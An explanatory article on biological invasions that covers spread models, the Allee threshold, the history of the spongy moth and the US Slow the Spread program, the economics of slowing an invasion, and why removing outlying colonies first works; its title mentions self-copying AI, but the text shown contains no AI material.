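# Slowing an invasion by removing its outlying colonies: the spongy moth program and the case of self-copying AI

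## How an invasion advances through local growth and distant colonies

A biological invasion is the arrival, establishment and spread of a species in a region where it did not evolve. Trade and travel move insects around the world at a growing rate, mostly by accident, but most of the species that arrive die out. Liebhold and Tobin (2008), in *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management*, count a species as established once its population is so large that natural extinction is very unlikely. It then spreads into the surrounding land, at rates that range from about a kilometer a year for some insects to several hundred for others.

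The spongy moth, *Lymantria dispar*, known in English as the gypsy moth until 2021, is a Eurasian forest insect that has been spreading through eastern North America for more than 150 years. *Recent Developments in Lymantria dispar Spread* (Walter and Liebhold, 2023) calls its advance arguably the best-studied biological invasion in the world. Survey crews in the United States set more than 200,000 traps for the moth every year, and maps of the catches typically show a main infestation, a front, and satellite colonies. The main infestation is the large, continuous area that the moth already occupies, and the front is the moving edge of that area. Mapmakers draw the front where the density of moths reaches a chosen level, because no line is visible on the ground. The distance the front moves in a year is the spread rate. Satellite colonies are small, separate populations beyond the front,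 in forest otherwise free of the moth, that began with a few insects from somewhere else.

### Local movement and long jumps

The simplest mathematical account of spread leaves satellite colonies out. In a model that the ecologist J. G. Skellam published in 1951, a population multiplies at a constant rate *r* while its members wander at random, and the diffusion coefficient *D* measures how quickly they scatter. After a time *t*, growth has multiplied the population by e^(*rt*). At a distance *x* from the starting point, scattering has thinned it by a factor of roughly e^(−*x*²/4*Dt*). The front stands where the two effects cancel, which is where *rt* = *x*²/4*Dt*, or *x* = 2*t*√(*rD*). Dividing by *t* gives the speed of the front:

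*V* = 2√(*rD*)

The right-hand side does not change with time, so the front moves at a steady speed. Doubling that speed takes a fourfold increase in either *r* or *D*. Liebhold and Tobin report that the formula comes close to the observed speed of advance for several species but fails for many others, mainly because it omits long-distance movement.

Most invading insects combine short local movement with occasional long jumps, a pattern ecologists call stratified dispersal. The two kinds of movement usually have different causes. Wind may carry a caterpillar to the next tree, while a truck carries eggs across several states. *The spread of non‐native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025) adds a middle range of tens to a couple of hundred kilometers, over which storms, birds and recreational boats can move an invader.

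A few long jumps can greatly speed up an invasion. As an invented example, suppose local movement carries a front forward 3 km a year and a vehicle drops eggs 30 km ahead of it. Suppose the new colony takes hold at once and expands in all directions at the same rate. After five years the front has advanced 15 km, the colony has a radius of 15 km, and the two merge. The far edge of the combined population is now 45 km from where the front started, a distance that local movement alone would have taken 15 years to cover.

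Real colonies take time to build up before they expand, so the gain is usually smaller than this. It can still be large. In the Argentine ant, populations that also made long jumps spread about three times as fast as those that moved only short distances. The front may also speed up as the invasion goes on, although this does not always happen. A growing population can send out more migrants, and each colony that survives expands and can become a source of migrants itself. Shigesada, Kawasaki and Takeda modeled this acceleration in 1995 by tracking the sizes of all the colonies founded by long-distance migrants. In their model, the expansion of the range depends on the speed of local diffusion, the length of the jumps and the rate at which migrants start new colonies. Jumps become rarer with distance from the front, so most satellite colonies are fairly near it.

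Haubrock and colleagues stress that a species spreads only where the individuals that move also survive and reproduce after they arrive. For a handful of insects in a forest with no others of their species, surviving and reproducing is often harder than getting there.

### The Allee threshold

In many species, individuals do worse when there are few others around. They may fail to find mates, or be too few to overwhelm predators or a host plant's defenses. This is called the Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Allee, who described it in the 1930s. If the effect is strong enough, it produces an Allee threshold, a density below which an isolated population shrinks to extinction on its own. Above the threshold, the population grows until it approaches the limit its habitat can support.

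A small calculation shows how such a threshold arises in a hypothetical insect colony with one generation a year and equal numbers of males and females. Each mated female leaves four offspring that survive to adulthood, two of them daughters, and an unmated female leaves none. The colony therefore doubles each generation if every female mates, and stays the same size if half of them do. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species*, which includes a model of the spongy moth, gives a simple rule for mating. If males search independently, the chance that no male finds a given female is e^(−*λm*), where *m* is the number of males and *λ* is the chance that a given male finds her. With *λ* set at 0.07, half the females mate when the colony has about ten males and ten females, which is its Allee threshold. The table follows one colony that starts above this threshold and one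 that starts below it, with rounded figures.

| Year | Females in the larger colony | Share that mate | Females in the smaller colony | Share that mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 65% | 6 | 34% |
| 1 | 20 | 74% | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 29 | 87% | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | fewer than 1 | – |

The insects in both colonies are equally fertile and equally good at searching, so the colonies differ only in size. An insecticide that killed 60 percent of the larger colony at the start would leave six females and six males, and the colony would then die out in the same way as the smaller one.

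The threshold is less sharp in the field than in a calculation. Bad weather or bad luck can wipe out a colony that began above it, and one that began below can survive by luck. *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions* (Tobin, Robinet and colleagues, 2009) therefore defines the threshold statistically, as the density at which half of all populations would be expected to replace themselves in the following year. Trap records confirm that the spongy moth has such a threshold and that its level varies between regions and years.

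Isolation also matters because insects that leave a satellite colony are not replaced by arrivals from neighboring colonies. Dispersal therefore makes each colony less likely to last, even though it is also how new colonies start. A steady supply of newcomers can instead lift a colony over the threshold.

The Allee effect also acts on the front, where numbers are low. When the ecologists Mark Lewis and Peter Kareiva added it to Skellam's model, the front still settled at a constant speed, but a lower one. If the effect is strong enough, the front can stop in habitat that would otherwise suit the species.

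### The spongy moth in North America

The North American invasion began with Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French artist and amateur entomologist interested in silk-producing insects. He reared the moth under netting behind a house in Medford, Massachusetts, near Boston, and some of the insects escaped in 1868 or 1869. According to an early state report that Tobin and colleagues cite, storm winds had torn the netting. Trouvelot searched for the insects and destroyed those he found. Neighbors first reported swarms of caterpillars and stripped trees about 12 years later. Massachusetts then tried and failed to eradicate the moth. By 1912 it had reached Vermont, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Connecticut, and a separate accidental introduction in the 1960s started another population in Michigan.

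The moth has one generation a year. *Slow the Spread* (Coleman and Liebhold, 2023), a Forest Service review of the national program against the insect, describes its life cycle. Eggs hatch in April or May, as the leaves of the host trees open. The caterpillars feed for six to eight weeks, pupate for about two more, and emerge as adults that do not eat and live for about a week. Only the males fly in the North American population, which descends from European stock. A female releases a scent that attracts males, mates, and lays a single mass of a few hundred to a thousand eggs close to where she emerged, and the eggs stay there through the winter.

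Those habits explain much of the Allee effect in this species. A female leaves no offspring if no male finds her within her few days of adult life. Males also tend to emerge before females, so in a sparse colony some have wandered off by the time the females are ready. Tobin and colleagues discounted inbreeding as another cause, since the whole North American population grew vigorously from a very small founding stock. They left open how much predators such as mice contribute.

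Spongy moths mostly move short distances on their own. Newly hatched caterpillars drift on silk threads, typically for ten to a few hundred meters, and adult males cover similar distances. In *Gypsy moth IPM*, a textbook chapter on managing the insect, McManus and Liebhold (2009) attribute its relatively slow spread to the flightless females. The front's rate of advance has ranged from 3 to 29 km a year.

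People cause many of the long jumps. Females lay eggs on tree trunks and rocks, but also on vehicles, firewood, outdoor equipment and household goods. According to the Entomological Society of America, the insect spends about ten months of the year as an egg, which leaves plenty of time for someone to move it. Between 1980 and 1990 California recorded more than 2,000 interceptions of the moth, mainly egg masses, on recreational vehicles and household shipments from 14 states and Canada. In 2005 a car bought on eBay carried several egg masses about 4,600 km from Connecticut to Oregon. Nearer the front, firewood is a likely carrier, because new colonies appear more often in counties where more people heat their homes with wood. Wind also carries the moth long distances, and storms blowing west across Lake Michigan probably helped it invade eastern Wisconsin. Nobody has established what share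 of satellite colonies each route accounts for.

Long jumps and the Allee threshold together may explain why the moth's range, according to county records, has surged forward every three or four years and then paused. Derek Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2006 that sparse populations at the front send out too few insects for new colonies to exceed the threshold, so most of those colonies die. Once the populations at the front are dense enough, they found colonies large enough to survive, and the range surges again. A later study in Virginia and West Virginia found surges in the years after outbreaks up to 100 km behind the edge of the range. Walter and Liebhold take the one-year delay between outbreak and surge as a sign that people had carried egg masses forward, since caterpillars or moths arriving directly would have shown up in the traps in the same year.

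The moth does its damage as a caterpillar, which can feed on more than 300 species of trees and shrubs and does best on oaks, poplars, willows, apples and some birches. The moth can be scarce enough to escape notice for years. Its numbers then build into an outbreak, which typically lasts one to three years until disease ends it. Since the 1920s the moth has defoliated more than 39 million hectares in the United States, counting repeat attacks on the same land, including 5.2 million in 1981. A healthy oak usually survives one defoliation by growing a second set of leaves, but several severe years in a row, or one severe year combined with drought, can kill it. Contact with the caterpillars' hairs also gives some people rashes and allergic reactions.

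After a century and a half, the moth occupies only about a third of the area in the United States where it could live. Much of the southern forest remains free of it, including the Cumberland Plateau, the southern Appalachians and the Ozarks, which Coleman and Liebhold rate as the areas most at risk.

In July 2021 the Entomological Society of America, which keeps the standard list of English insect names, dropped "gypsy moth" because "gypsy" is a slur against the Romani people and the name tied a persecuted group to a pest that governments try to exterminate. It adopted "spongy moth" in March 2022, after the insect's sponge-like egg masses and its French name, *spongieuse*. The US Department of Agriculture's plant and animal health agency adopted the new name that December, and began calling a group of Asian relatives whose females can fly the "flighted spongy moth complex" (APHIS 2022).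 Older publications have the former name in their titles.

### Eradication, suppression, quarantine and containment

US policy toward the moth has four aims, each tied to a different place. One is eradication, which means removing every individual from a defined area. Agencies attempt it where the moth has not yet established itself, such as the western states, but none now tries to eradicate the moth from all of North America. Since 1967, federal and state agencies have eradicated local populations in 26 states, removing new arrivals hundreds or thousands of kilometers from the front.

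Inside the main infestation, the aim is to suppress outbreaks. Crews spray forests and neighborhoods where egg counts suggest heavy defoliation in the coming season, to protect trees and spare residents. Participation is voluntary, and the Forest Service, state or local governments, and landowners usually share the cost. Spraying succeeds if the trees keep their leaves that summer. It does not eliminate the moth, and another outbreak may follow some years later.

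Federal quarantine rules dating from 1912 restrict how people move items likely to carry the moth out of infested counties. This reduces the number of long jumps but does not kill insects in the infested areas. McManus and Liebhold credit the rules with slowing accidental transport, but estimate that thousands of eggs, caterpillars and other life stages still reach uninfested regions each year.

Containment means stopping or slowing the front while the main infestation remains. McManus and Liebhold think stopping this moth is probably impossible and regard slowing it as the realistic goal. The Slow the Spread program, nationwide since 2000, works toward that goal in a strip about 100 km wide along the front, from the upper Midwest to the coast of North Carolina. Crews there look for satellite colonies and try to eliminate them. Entomologists often say that the program "eradicates" a colony,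 which is accurate for that patch of forest, but the aim for the region is still containment. The program can therefore succeed even if the moth is never removed from the land behind the front.

The boundaries between these zones move as the moth spreads. The first counties in Wisconsin came under quarantine in 1998, and ten years later the quarantine covered about half the state.

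## Deciding whether to eradicate, slow or leave an invasion alone

An agency facing an established invader can try to eradicate it, stop or slow its advance, or let it spread and deal with the damage. Governments in the United States made one large attempt to eradicate the spongy moth and set up two barrier zones against it before they turned to slowing it.

### Eradication and barrier programs before 2000

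Massachusetts passed its first law against the moth in March 1890 and set aside $25,000 for the work. It was probably the first state law in the country to require the extermination of an insect, according to *Appraisal Program and Proposed Plan to Prevent Spread of the Moths* (Perry 1955), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin. The law let crews enter private property. They burned egg masses or soaked them in creosote, sprayed trees with arsenic compounds, and tied burlap around trunks so they could kill the caterpillars sheltering underneath. By the end of 1899 even slight damage was hard to find. Some taxpayers saw no reason to keep paying, and the state virtually abandoned the work in February 1900. By 1903 the moth was as abundant as ever in many places, and the committee in charge concluded that the state had lost its chance to exterminate it.

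Eradication worked against smaller, isolated populations. In 1920 inspectors found a severe infestation in New Jersey, in a stand of blue spruces imported from Holland nine years earlier. Crews had eliminated it by 1935, and the state was still free of the moth when Perry wrote. The main infestation later spread to New Jersey.

The first barrier zone dates from 1923 and ran from the Canadian border to Long Island, along the Champlain and Hudson valleys. State and federal crews treated infestations inside the zone, and individual states treated land to the east of it. The moth had overrun the zone by 1939. In 1941 two outside reviewers urged the government to continue, arguing that each dollar spent on holding the moth back would save many later, but funding and treatment stopped later that year when the United States entered the Second World War. Coleman and Liebhold credit the barrier with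 slowing the moth. *A National Program to Contain the Gypsy Moth* (Sharov, Leonard and colleagues, 2002) counts it as a failure because the range kept expanding. The two verdicts are compatible because the barrier could slow the moth's spread without stopping it.

Eradication was considered again after the war. In 1951 the Secretary of Agriculture appointed a study group, which recommended treating the whole infested area within five years. The group estimated that this would cost $25 million, compared with nearly $100 million to continue the existing program for 50 years. A 1952 survey found the moth on about 12 million hectares of New England and New York, with some 40 million hectares of vulnerable oak woodland to the south and west. The department decided against eradication. According to Perry, several states were reluctant to take part, some people doubted that it could be done, and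 the government needed to save money.

The department proposed a second barrier zone instead. That program ran from 1953 to 1958 in New York, Vermont and Connecticut and relied heavily on spraying the insecticide DDT. It ended after the moth overran this zone too. The spraying drew strong criticism, most famously in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), and the environmental harm eventually led the government to stop using DDT.

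A better way of finding sparse colonies arrived in 1970, when chemists identified the female moth's scent. Earlier crews had counted egg masses or baited traps with live females. A synthetic version of the scent made it practical to survey whole regions with cheap traps. Three projects then developed the methods that the national program uses:

- The Maryland project (1983–1987) covered about 20,000 hectares in five counties and cost $441,200 a year. Crews set traps 1 km apart and tried insecticides, sterile insects, parasites and synthetic scent. Moths were so scarce in both the managed area and the comparison area that nobody could tell how well the treatments worked. The project did show that agencies could run such a program across varied countryside.
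- The Appalachian project (1988–1992) covered 5.19 million hectares in Virginia and West Virginia. Crews treated nearly 248,000 hectares, almost all of it with either diflubenzuron, an insecticide that disrupts caterpillars' growth, or a soil bacterium that kills the caterpillars that eat it.
- The Slow the Spread pilot project (1992–1999) worked in parts of Virginia, West Virginia, North Carolina and northern Michigan, on about $2.7 million a year in the mid-1990s. Crews treated about 90,000 hectares, nearly a third of it with mating disruption, which means spreading synthetic female scent so that males fail to find females.

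The Maryland and Appalachian projects ended on schedule after five years. The national program replaced the pilot in 2000, after the front in the Appalachians had slowed by more than half. The national goal is to cut the spread rate by 60 percent, from 19.6 km a year to less than 7.8.

### What delay is worth

Slowing the moth can be worthwhile even though it will reach the same forests in the end, because damage in the distant future costs less, in today's money, than the same damage now. Economists express this with a discount rate, *r*, the yearly rate at which they discount future money. At a rate of 4 percent, $100 of damage 30 years from now counts as about $30 today.

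Suppose the front is *L* kilometers long and a program cuts the spread rate by *u* kilometers a year. Each year the program keeps another *Lu* square kilometers free of the invader. After *t* years the protected area is *Lut*. If an infested square kilometer suffers *D* dollars of damage every year, the damage avoided in that year is *DLut*. Multiplying by e^(−*rt*) converts it to today's money, and adding up all future years gives the total benefit:

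*B* = ∫₀^∞ *DLut* e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *DLu*/*r*²

The discount rate appears squared because the calculation sums over time twice. A square kilometer kept free indefinitely saves *D* dollars every year, which is worth *D*/*r* today. The program protects another *Lu* square kilometers each year it runs, and adding up the present value of those yearly gains divides by *r* again.

In an invented example, an invasion front is 2,000 km long, and a program slows its advance by 12 km a year, close to the national program's goal. The invasion causes $50 of damage per square kilometer a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Each year the program protects another 24,000 square kilometers, which adds $1.2 million to the yearly damage avoided. The present value of this benefit is $1.2 million divided by 0.04², or $750 million. If the program costs $10 million a year forever, the present value of its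 cost is $10 million divided by 0.04, or $250 million, which is a third of the benefit.

Most of that benefit comes late. The damage avoided in a single year does not exceed the $10 million annual cost until the program has run for more than eight years. The ratio of benefits to costs therefore depends heavily on the discount rate. It is 6 at a rate of 2 percent, 1.7 at 7 percent, and 1 at 12 percent.

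The benefit also depends on when the damage happens and how long it lasts. The example assumes that damage starts as soon as the front passes, but outbreaks may take years to develop. A ten-year lag would reduce the benefit from $750 million to about $500 million. If each square kilometer suffered $50 of damage only once, the benefit would be $30 million, far less than the cost. *Benefits of invasion prevention*, a simulation study of how delays and persistent damage affect such calculations, also stresses the timing of damage after a species arrives.

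The formula also assumes unlimited room ahead of the front. In reality the invader eventually fills its potential range, and from then on the program has nothing left to protect. Let *v* be the spread rate without a program and *R* the distance from the front to the far edge of the range. The invader fills the range in *R*/*v* years if nobody slows it, and in *R*/(*v* − *u*) years if the program runs. The benefit becomes:

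*B* = (*DL*/*r*²) × [*v*(1 − e^(−*rR*/*v*)) − (*v* − *u*)(1 − e^(−*rR*/(*v* − *u*)))]

When *R* is very large, both exponential terms approach zero and the new formula reduces to the earlier one. The table applies the new formula to the same example, with an unmanaged spread rate of 20 km a year. It assumes that the front stays the same length and that the program runs until the invader has filled its range.

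| Distance left to invade | Years to fill it without the program | Years to fill it with the program | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 km | 80 | 200 | $699 million | $250 million |
| 800 km | 40 | 100 | $507 million | $245 million |
| 400 km | 20 | 50 | $256 million | $216 million |
| 200 km | 10 | 25 | $96 million | $158 million |

On these numbers, slowing the front stops being worthwhile when it has a little over 300 km left to spread. If the damage were costlier, slowing would stay worthwhile until the front was closer to the edge of the range. An agency could also get a better return than these figures show by ending the program before the invasion fills the remaining land.

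Delay may also allow time for better ways of controlling the invader to turn up, a benefit the formula leaves out. In 1989, for example, biologists in Connecticut found a Japanese fungus killing large numbers of spongy moth caterpillars. The fungus, which people had probably brought in by accident, spread quickly through the infested area and now often helps to end outbreaks. The moth therefore had one more natural enemy when it reached new forests after 1989.

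### When each choice is best

In 1998, Alexei Sharov and Andrew Liebhold built a fuller economic model in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*. The manager in their model chooses a target spread rate. A positive rate means the front still advances, zero means it stands still, and a negative rate means it retreats until the invader is gone. Lower targets bring larger benefits but cost more, as Sharov (2004) explained in a later paper with the same title. In the model, the best target is the one with the highest present value of benefits minus costs.

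That value can have two peaks, one at eradication and one at some slower rate of advance, and the manager should choose the higher. Eradication can be a peak because success ends both the damage and the yearly spending, while an agency that only holds the front in place has to spend heavily every year indefinitely.

Sharov and Liebhold found that the best choice shifts from eradication to slowing, and finally to doing nothing, as the infested area grows. If a circular infestation doubles in radius, its front doubles in length but its area quadruples, so the cost of treating the whole area rises faster than the cost of working along the edge. The length of the front matters less to the choice between slowing and doing nothing. Doubling its length roughly doubles both the land to protect and the cost of patrolling, so the ratio of benefits to costs barely changes.

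Less damage per square kilometer or a higher discount rate shifts the choice in the same direction. A high discount rate especially weakens the case for eradication, because its costs are concentrated in the early years while its benefits last indefinitely. Slowing can still be worthwhile when only a relatively small area remains uninfested, but the benefit shrinks with that area.

In the model, stopping the front exactly where it stands is the best choice only if a natural barrier helps. The simple formula suggests why. In the invented example, reducing the spread rate by another kilometer a year is worth $62.5 million, whether that stops a slowly advancing front or makes a stationary one retreat. If the last reduction needed to stop the front is worth its cost, a further reduction that makes it retreat usually will be too, unless costs jump at exactly that point. Costs can jump at a natural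 barrier, where holding the front is cheap because few invaders get across, but driving it back means treating good habitat.

The 1953 barrier plan used such places by leaving a gap in the eastern Adirondacks, where climate and growing conditions were already unfavorable to the moth. Perry found no comparable obstacle to the south, because susceptible oak forest ran almost continuously from southeastern New York into the Appalachians. Lampert and Liebhold later studied how to use gaps in the distribution of the moth's host trees in the same way, in *Optimal strategies for utilizing host plant distributions to slow the spread*.

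Eradication is a poor choice if it is unlikely to succeed. At a 4 percent discount rate, the study group's five-year eradication plan of 1951 would have cost about $22 million in present value, compared with about $43 million for the 50-year program. If the eradication attempt had failed, the government would have had to resume the older program in the sixth year. On control costs alone, the attempt was therefore worthwhile only if it had at least a 40 percent chance of success. Counting the damage avoided after a success would lower that threshold, while counting the harm from spraying 12 million hectares with 1950s insecticides would raise it. After the failure in Massachusetts, officials had reason to doubt that the chance was that high.

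### Published estimates and actual spending

Several published estimates put the benefits of slowing the moth at about three times the costs or more. The most influential come from W. A. Leuschner and colleagues at Virginia Tech, who counted losses of timber and recreation and the costs of outbreaks to homeowners and governments. As Coleman and Liebhold report these estimates, the benefits of a 60 percent reduction in the spread rate were 2.78 times the costs if the moth did damage only once in each place, and 21.6 times the costs if it did damage every year. The true ratio is probably between these, because outbreaks recur, but not every year.

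Sharov, Liebhold and Roberts (1998), in *Optimizing the use of barrier zones to slow the spread*, estimated that a barrier zone would cost less than a quarter of its expected benefits over 25 years. Sills (2009), in *Balancing the costs and benefits of slowing the spread of gypsy moth*, also counted the treatment and quarantine costs that arise once the moth reaches outbreak levels. Coleman and Liebhold report that Sills found a return of three to one and a net benefit of $21 million to $33 million between 2006 and 2026. That return and net benefit are hard to reconcile, because a threefold return on about $10 million a year would leave a net benefit of well over $100 million across 20 years at ordinary discount rates. The two figures are presumably based on different counts of costs or benefits.

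Leuschner's figures are still in use. The State of Indiana's *Economic Analysis* (2025) put the benefits of that year's treatments at 8.5 times their cost. The 2026 edition put them at 260 times. Both assume that an infestation does damage only in its first year and that the program slows the front by 60 percent however much land crews treat. Indiana planned to treat about 14,700 hectares in 2025 and about 260 in 2026, so the cost fell from $539,734 to $14,302. A shorter front within the state reduced the estimated benefit only from $4.6 million to $3.7 million. Neither analysis lists the trap survey as a separate cost. The ratio of 260 to 1 is therefore little help in judging whether the program as a whole is worth its cost.

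The dollar values behind these ratios are more useful than the ratios. Indiana values keeping a square kilometer free for another year's advance at about $1,460 if damage happens once, and about $11,300 if it recurs every year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the $50 of yearly damage in the invented example comes to $1,250 per square kilometer, slightly below the lower Indiana value. A program the size of the national one would still return about three times its cost at that level of damage, provided the invasion had plenty of room left to spread.

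Between 2000 and 2020 the national program spent an average of $4.59 million a year on trapping and $5.47 million on treatment, about $10 million in all. Trapping took a larger share of the pilot project's money. *The Cost of Slowing the Spread of the Gypsy Moth* (Mayo, Straka and Leonard, 2003) reports that 59 percent of spending in 1993–1995 went to trapping, 28 percent to treatment and 13 percent to managing data. Finding colonies is expensive because crews must search the whole barrier zone but treat only the places where they find moths.

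Slowing an invasion mostly benefits places the invader has not yet reached, but the people who pay for it do not always live there. Perry argued in 1955 that the federal government should therefore take full responsibility for preventing the moth's further spread, and share the cost of other control work with the states.

### Containment still requires local eradication

*A review and refinement of the concept of containment* (Grice, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), which examines efforts against invasive plants, concludes that many infestations are no easier to contain than to eradicate. Containment may therefore not be an option for an agency that is unable to eradicate an invader. The paper defines containment as deliberate action to prevent a species from establishing and reproducing beyond a chosen area. Because long jumps are partly a matter of chance, some plants will eventually cross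 any boundary. The agency then has to eliminate the new population on the far side, which is eradication on a small scale. If it cannot find or kill such populations, it cannot contain the species.

The spongy moth meets this requirement better than many invaders do. Scent traps reveal sparse colonies, and the Allee threshold means crews do not have to kill every insect. Sharov, Leonard and colleagues reported in 2002 that most of the colonies treated under the program never reappeared. The program was then treating about 111,000 hectares a year, a small fraction of the area the moth already occupied. Agencies can therefore be able to eliminate scattered colonies even when they cannot clear the main infestation.

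Slowing a front also leaves more room for error than containment in Grice and colleagues' strict sense, which means keeping the invader behind a fixed line and fails if one colony lasts beyond it. When the aim is only to slow the front, a missed colony shortens the delay, and crews may still find it the following year.

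## Choosing the target: outlying colonies or the main infestation

An agency that cannot afford to treat a whole invasion has to choose where its crews will work. The number of invaders they kill in a day is a poor measure of how much land the invader will go on to occupy. That number is higher in the main infestation, and Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Living on the Edge*, a review of research on invasion fronts, that managers often concentrate there because the high numbers make the work look efficient.

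### The geometry of small colonies

The classic argument for treating satellite colonies first comes from Moody and Mack (1988), in *Controlling the spread of plant invasions*. They modeled a plant growing outward from one large patch and several small ones. In their simplest model, the manager acts only once, and whatever remains then expands freely.

The argument depends on how circles grow. A circle of radius *r* that expands by a distance *d* in every direction ends up with an area of

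π(*r* + *d*)² = π*r*² + 2π*rd* + π*d*²

The last term does not depend on *r*, so every colony adds at least π*d*² of new ground, however small it was at the start, and 25 colonies add at least 25 times that. The main infestation is a single circle, so it adds that term only once. Trimming its edge makes the circle a little smaller but does not reduce the number of circles.

In an invented example, a main infestation has a radius of 10 km and 25 satellite colonies each have a radius of 1 km. Every radius grows by 1 km a year for five years. The satellites initially cover 78.5 square kilometers, a fifth of the invaded area. Removing a ring of the same area from the edge of the main infestation would reduce its radius to 8.66 km.

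| Action at the start | Area removed | Invaded area after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3,534 km² |
| Remove the 25 satellites | 78.5 km² | 707 km² |
| Remove a ring from the main infestation | 78.5 km² | 3,414 km² |
| Remove the whole main infestation | 314 km² | 2,827 km² |

Removing the satellites prevents about 2,827 square kilometers of invasion, and removing the ring prevents about 121, a ratio of 23 to 1. Clearing the entire main infestation takes four times as much work as clearing the satellites and prevents a quarter as much invasion. The 23-to-1 ratio hardly depends on the number of satellites, since it is 24 to 1 with five instead of 25.

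The example makes five assumptions, which differ in how much they matter:

- All colonies expand at the same rate. The satellites would have to expand by only about 50 meters a year, a twentieth of the main infestation's rate, before the ring became the equally good choice. Colonies below the Allee threshold do worse than that, since they shrink without treatment, and removing them gains nothing.
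- No two colonies overlap. In practice many satellites are close to the front, which would soon have reached the same land anyway. Removing a satellite centered 2 km beyond the edge of the main infestation avoids about 26 square kilometers over the five years, compared with 113 for a distant one. That is still about five times the return from the ring for each square kilometer treated.
- Crews find every satellite. They could miss most of them and still do better than by trimming the edge, because removing just two of the 25 avoids 226 square kilometers.
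- A square kilometer costs the same to treat everywhere. The two choices would break even if satellites cost 23 times as much per square kilometer, including the cost of finding them.
- The main infestation founds no new colonies. Suppose instead that it does, and that the same money could stop it from founding any for five years. This would avoid as much invasion as removing the existing satellites only if the main infestation would otherwise have founded more than 16 colonies a year.

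The geometry therefore leaves a wide margin for error, but crews will have to keep returning because a main infestation that stays in place will keep producing new colonies.

### Repeated searches

Moody and Mack then simulated repeated control. The simulated invasion began as one large patch and could continually found new satellites. At each round of control, the manager reduced the main patch, destroyed some of the satellites, or did both. Moody and Mack varied how fast the patches grew, how often new satellites appeared, how much of the main patch the manager removed, and what share of the satellites the manager found and destroyed. Under all these conditions, destroying even 30 percent of the satellites made control much more effective.

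Such a small share can have such a large effect because the effect of the searches compounds from year to year. In another invented example, a main infestation founds two satellites a year, and each expands by 1 km a year without meeting another. At the end of each year, crews destroy a random share of all the satellites present. The table gives the average area of the surviving satellites after ten years.

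| Share of satellites destroyed each year | Area of surviving satellites |
|---|---|
| None | 2,419 km² |
| 10% | 1,083 km² |
| 30% | 200 km² |
| 50% | 37 km² |
| 70% | 7 km² |

Destroying 30 percent of the satellites each year reduces the area by 92 percent. A satellite has to escape ten searches in a row to reach a radius of 10 km, and fewer than 3 percent do. Destroying more than 50 percent a year saves little additional land.

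This calculation assumes that crews have a new chance to find each missed colony the following year. If crews always found the same 30 percent and always missed the rest, 1,693 square kilometers would remain instead of 200. Colonies that crews miss repeatedly, perhaps on land they may not enter or where their methods work poorly, are therefore much more dangerous than colonies they miss by chance.

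### Tests on cordgrass and trees

*Simulating control strategies for a spatially structured weed invasion* (Grevstad, 2005) applied the idea to smooth cordgrass, *Spartina alterniflora*, a grass from the Atlantic coast of North America that has invaded tidal mudflats on the Pacific coast. Its seeds land on open mud and grow into round patches, which spread by underground stems and eventually merge into a continuous meadow. The meadow is the main infestation, and the outlying patches are the satellite colonies.

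Grevstad simulated a mudflat 120 meters square, divided into one-square-meter cells. The patches widened by 0.77 meters a year, the rate Grevstad had measured on aerial photographs of Willapa Bay in Washington State. Four plants grew and spread for 20 years before control began. Simulated crews then removed a fixed area of grass each year, starting either with the outlying patches or with the meadow.

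Starting with the outlying patches was better at every level of effort. When crews removed 500 square meters a year, this approach eradicated the grass 16.6 years sooner and with 44 percent less total work. At 1,500 square meters a year the advantage was smaller, and eradication took 5.8 years instead of 7.8 and required 24 percent less work. Working faster generally reduced the total area crews had to remove by 50 to 75 percent, because the grass had less time to grow back.

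The gains in Grevstad's simulation are far below 23 to 1 because the crews eventually removed all the grass, whether they started with the outlying colonies or the main infestation. The order affected only how much the grass grew in the meantime. A containment program leaves the main infestation in place, so it needs a different test.

In *Cross-scale management strategies for optimal control of trees invading from source plantations*, Caplat, Hui and colleagues (2013) simulated trees spreading from plantations that the owners wanted to keep, so crews never cleared the original source. The simulated region was 8 km wide, and each run covered 60 years. They compared clearing the stands farthest from the source first, the densest stands first, and the stands on good habitat first. They traced the habitat approach to a landscape model that Higgins, Richardson and Cowling published in 2000.

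Across 2,880 combinations of conditions, the amount of clearing mattered more than which stands were cleared. Within a single landscape, clearing the most distant stands consistently gave the best results. Across a region with several plantations, the best choice also depended on habitat quality and how the trees reproduced. These results support clearing outlying stands even when the source remains, but they also suggest that choosing targets well cannot make up for clearing too little.

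### When the main infestation supplies the colonies

The case for removing outlying colonies weakens if the main infestation quickly replaces them. In 2000, Wadsworth and colleagues simulated the spread of riverside weeds and concluded that controlling outlying colonies could work where most spread was over short distances, but not where seeds traveled far, particularly along waterways. Seeds from a patch upstream can keep reaching the cleared banks below it, so crews may have to clear the same places repeatedly.

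Treating the source is not always the better choice in rivers, however. The 2025 review by Haubrock and colleagues describes simulations in which control at the front worked better than control of the core, especially for fast-moving species in branching river systems. Where the new arrivals come from and which way they move probably matter more than whether there is a river.

Taylor and Hastings (2005), in *Finding optimal control strategies for invasive species*, studied how the size of the budget affects the choice. They modeled cordgrass in a Washington estuary and grouped the plants by how densely cordgrass grew around them. Scattered plants spread faster through underground growth, but plants in dense meadows produced more seed. The low seed production of scattered plants is an Allee effect, but it is weaker than the spongy moth's because an isolated patch can still expand without seed.

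Taylor and Hastings used a genetic algorithm, a computer search that repeatedly varies and recombines its best solutions, to find the best way to divide a yearly budget. With a small or medium budget, managers could eradicate the species only by removing the scattered plants first, but with a large budget it was better to start with the dense areas. When they took the Allee effect out of the model, starting with the scattered plants was always best.

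A likely explanation is that a well-funded program can remove the main source of seed quickly and then reach the scattered plants before they have spread far. An underfunded program would spend years clearing the meadow while the outlying patches expanded. Taylor and Hastings still recommended starting with the scattered plants, because managers cannot count on future budgets. An agency that cannot expect to clear the main infestation is in a similar position to one with a small budget.

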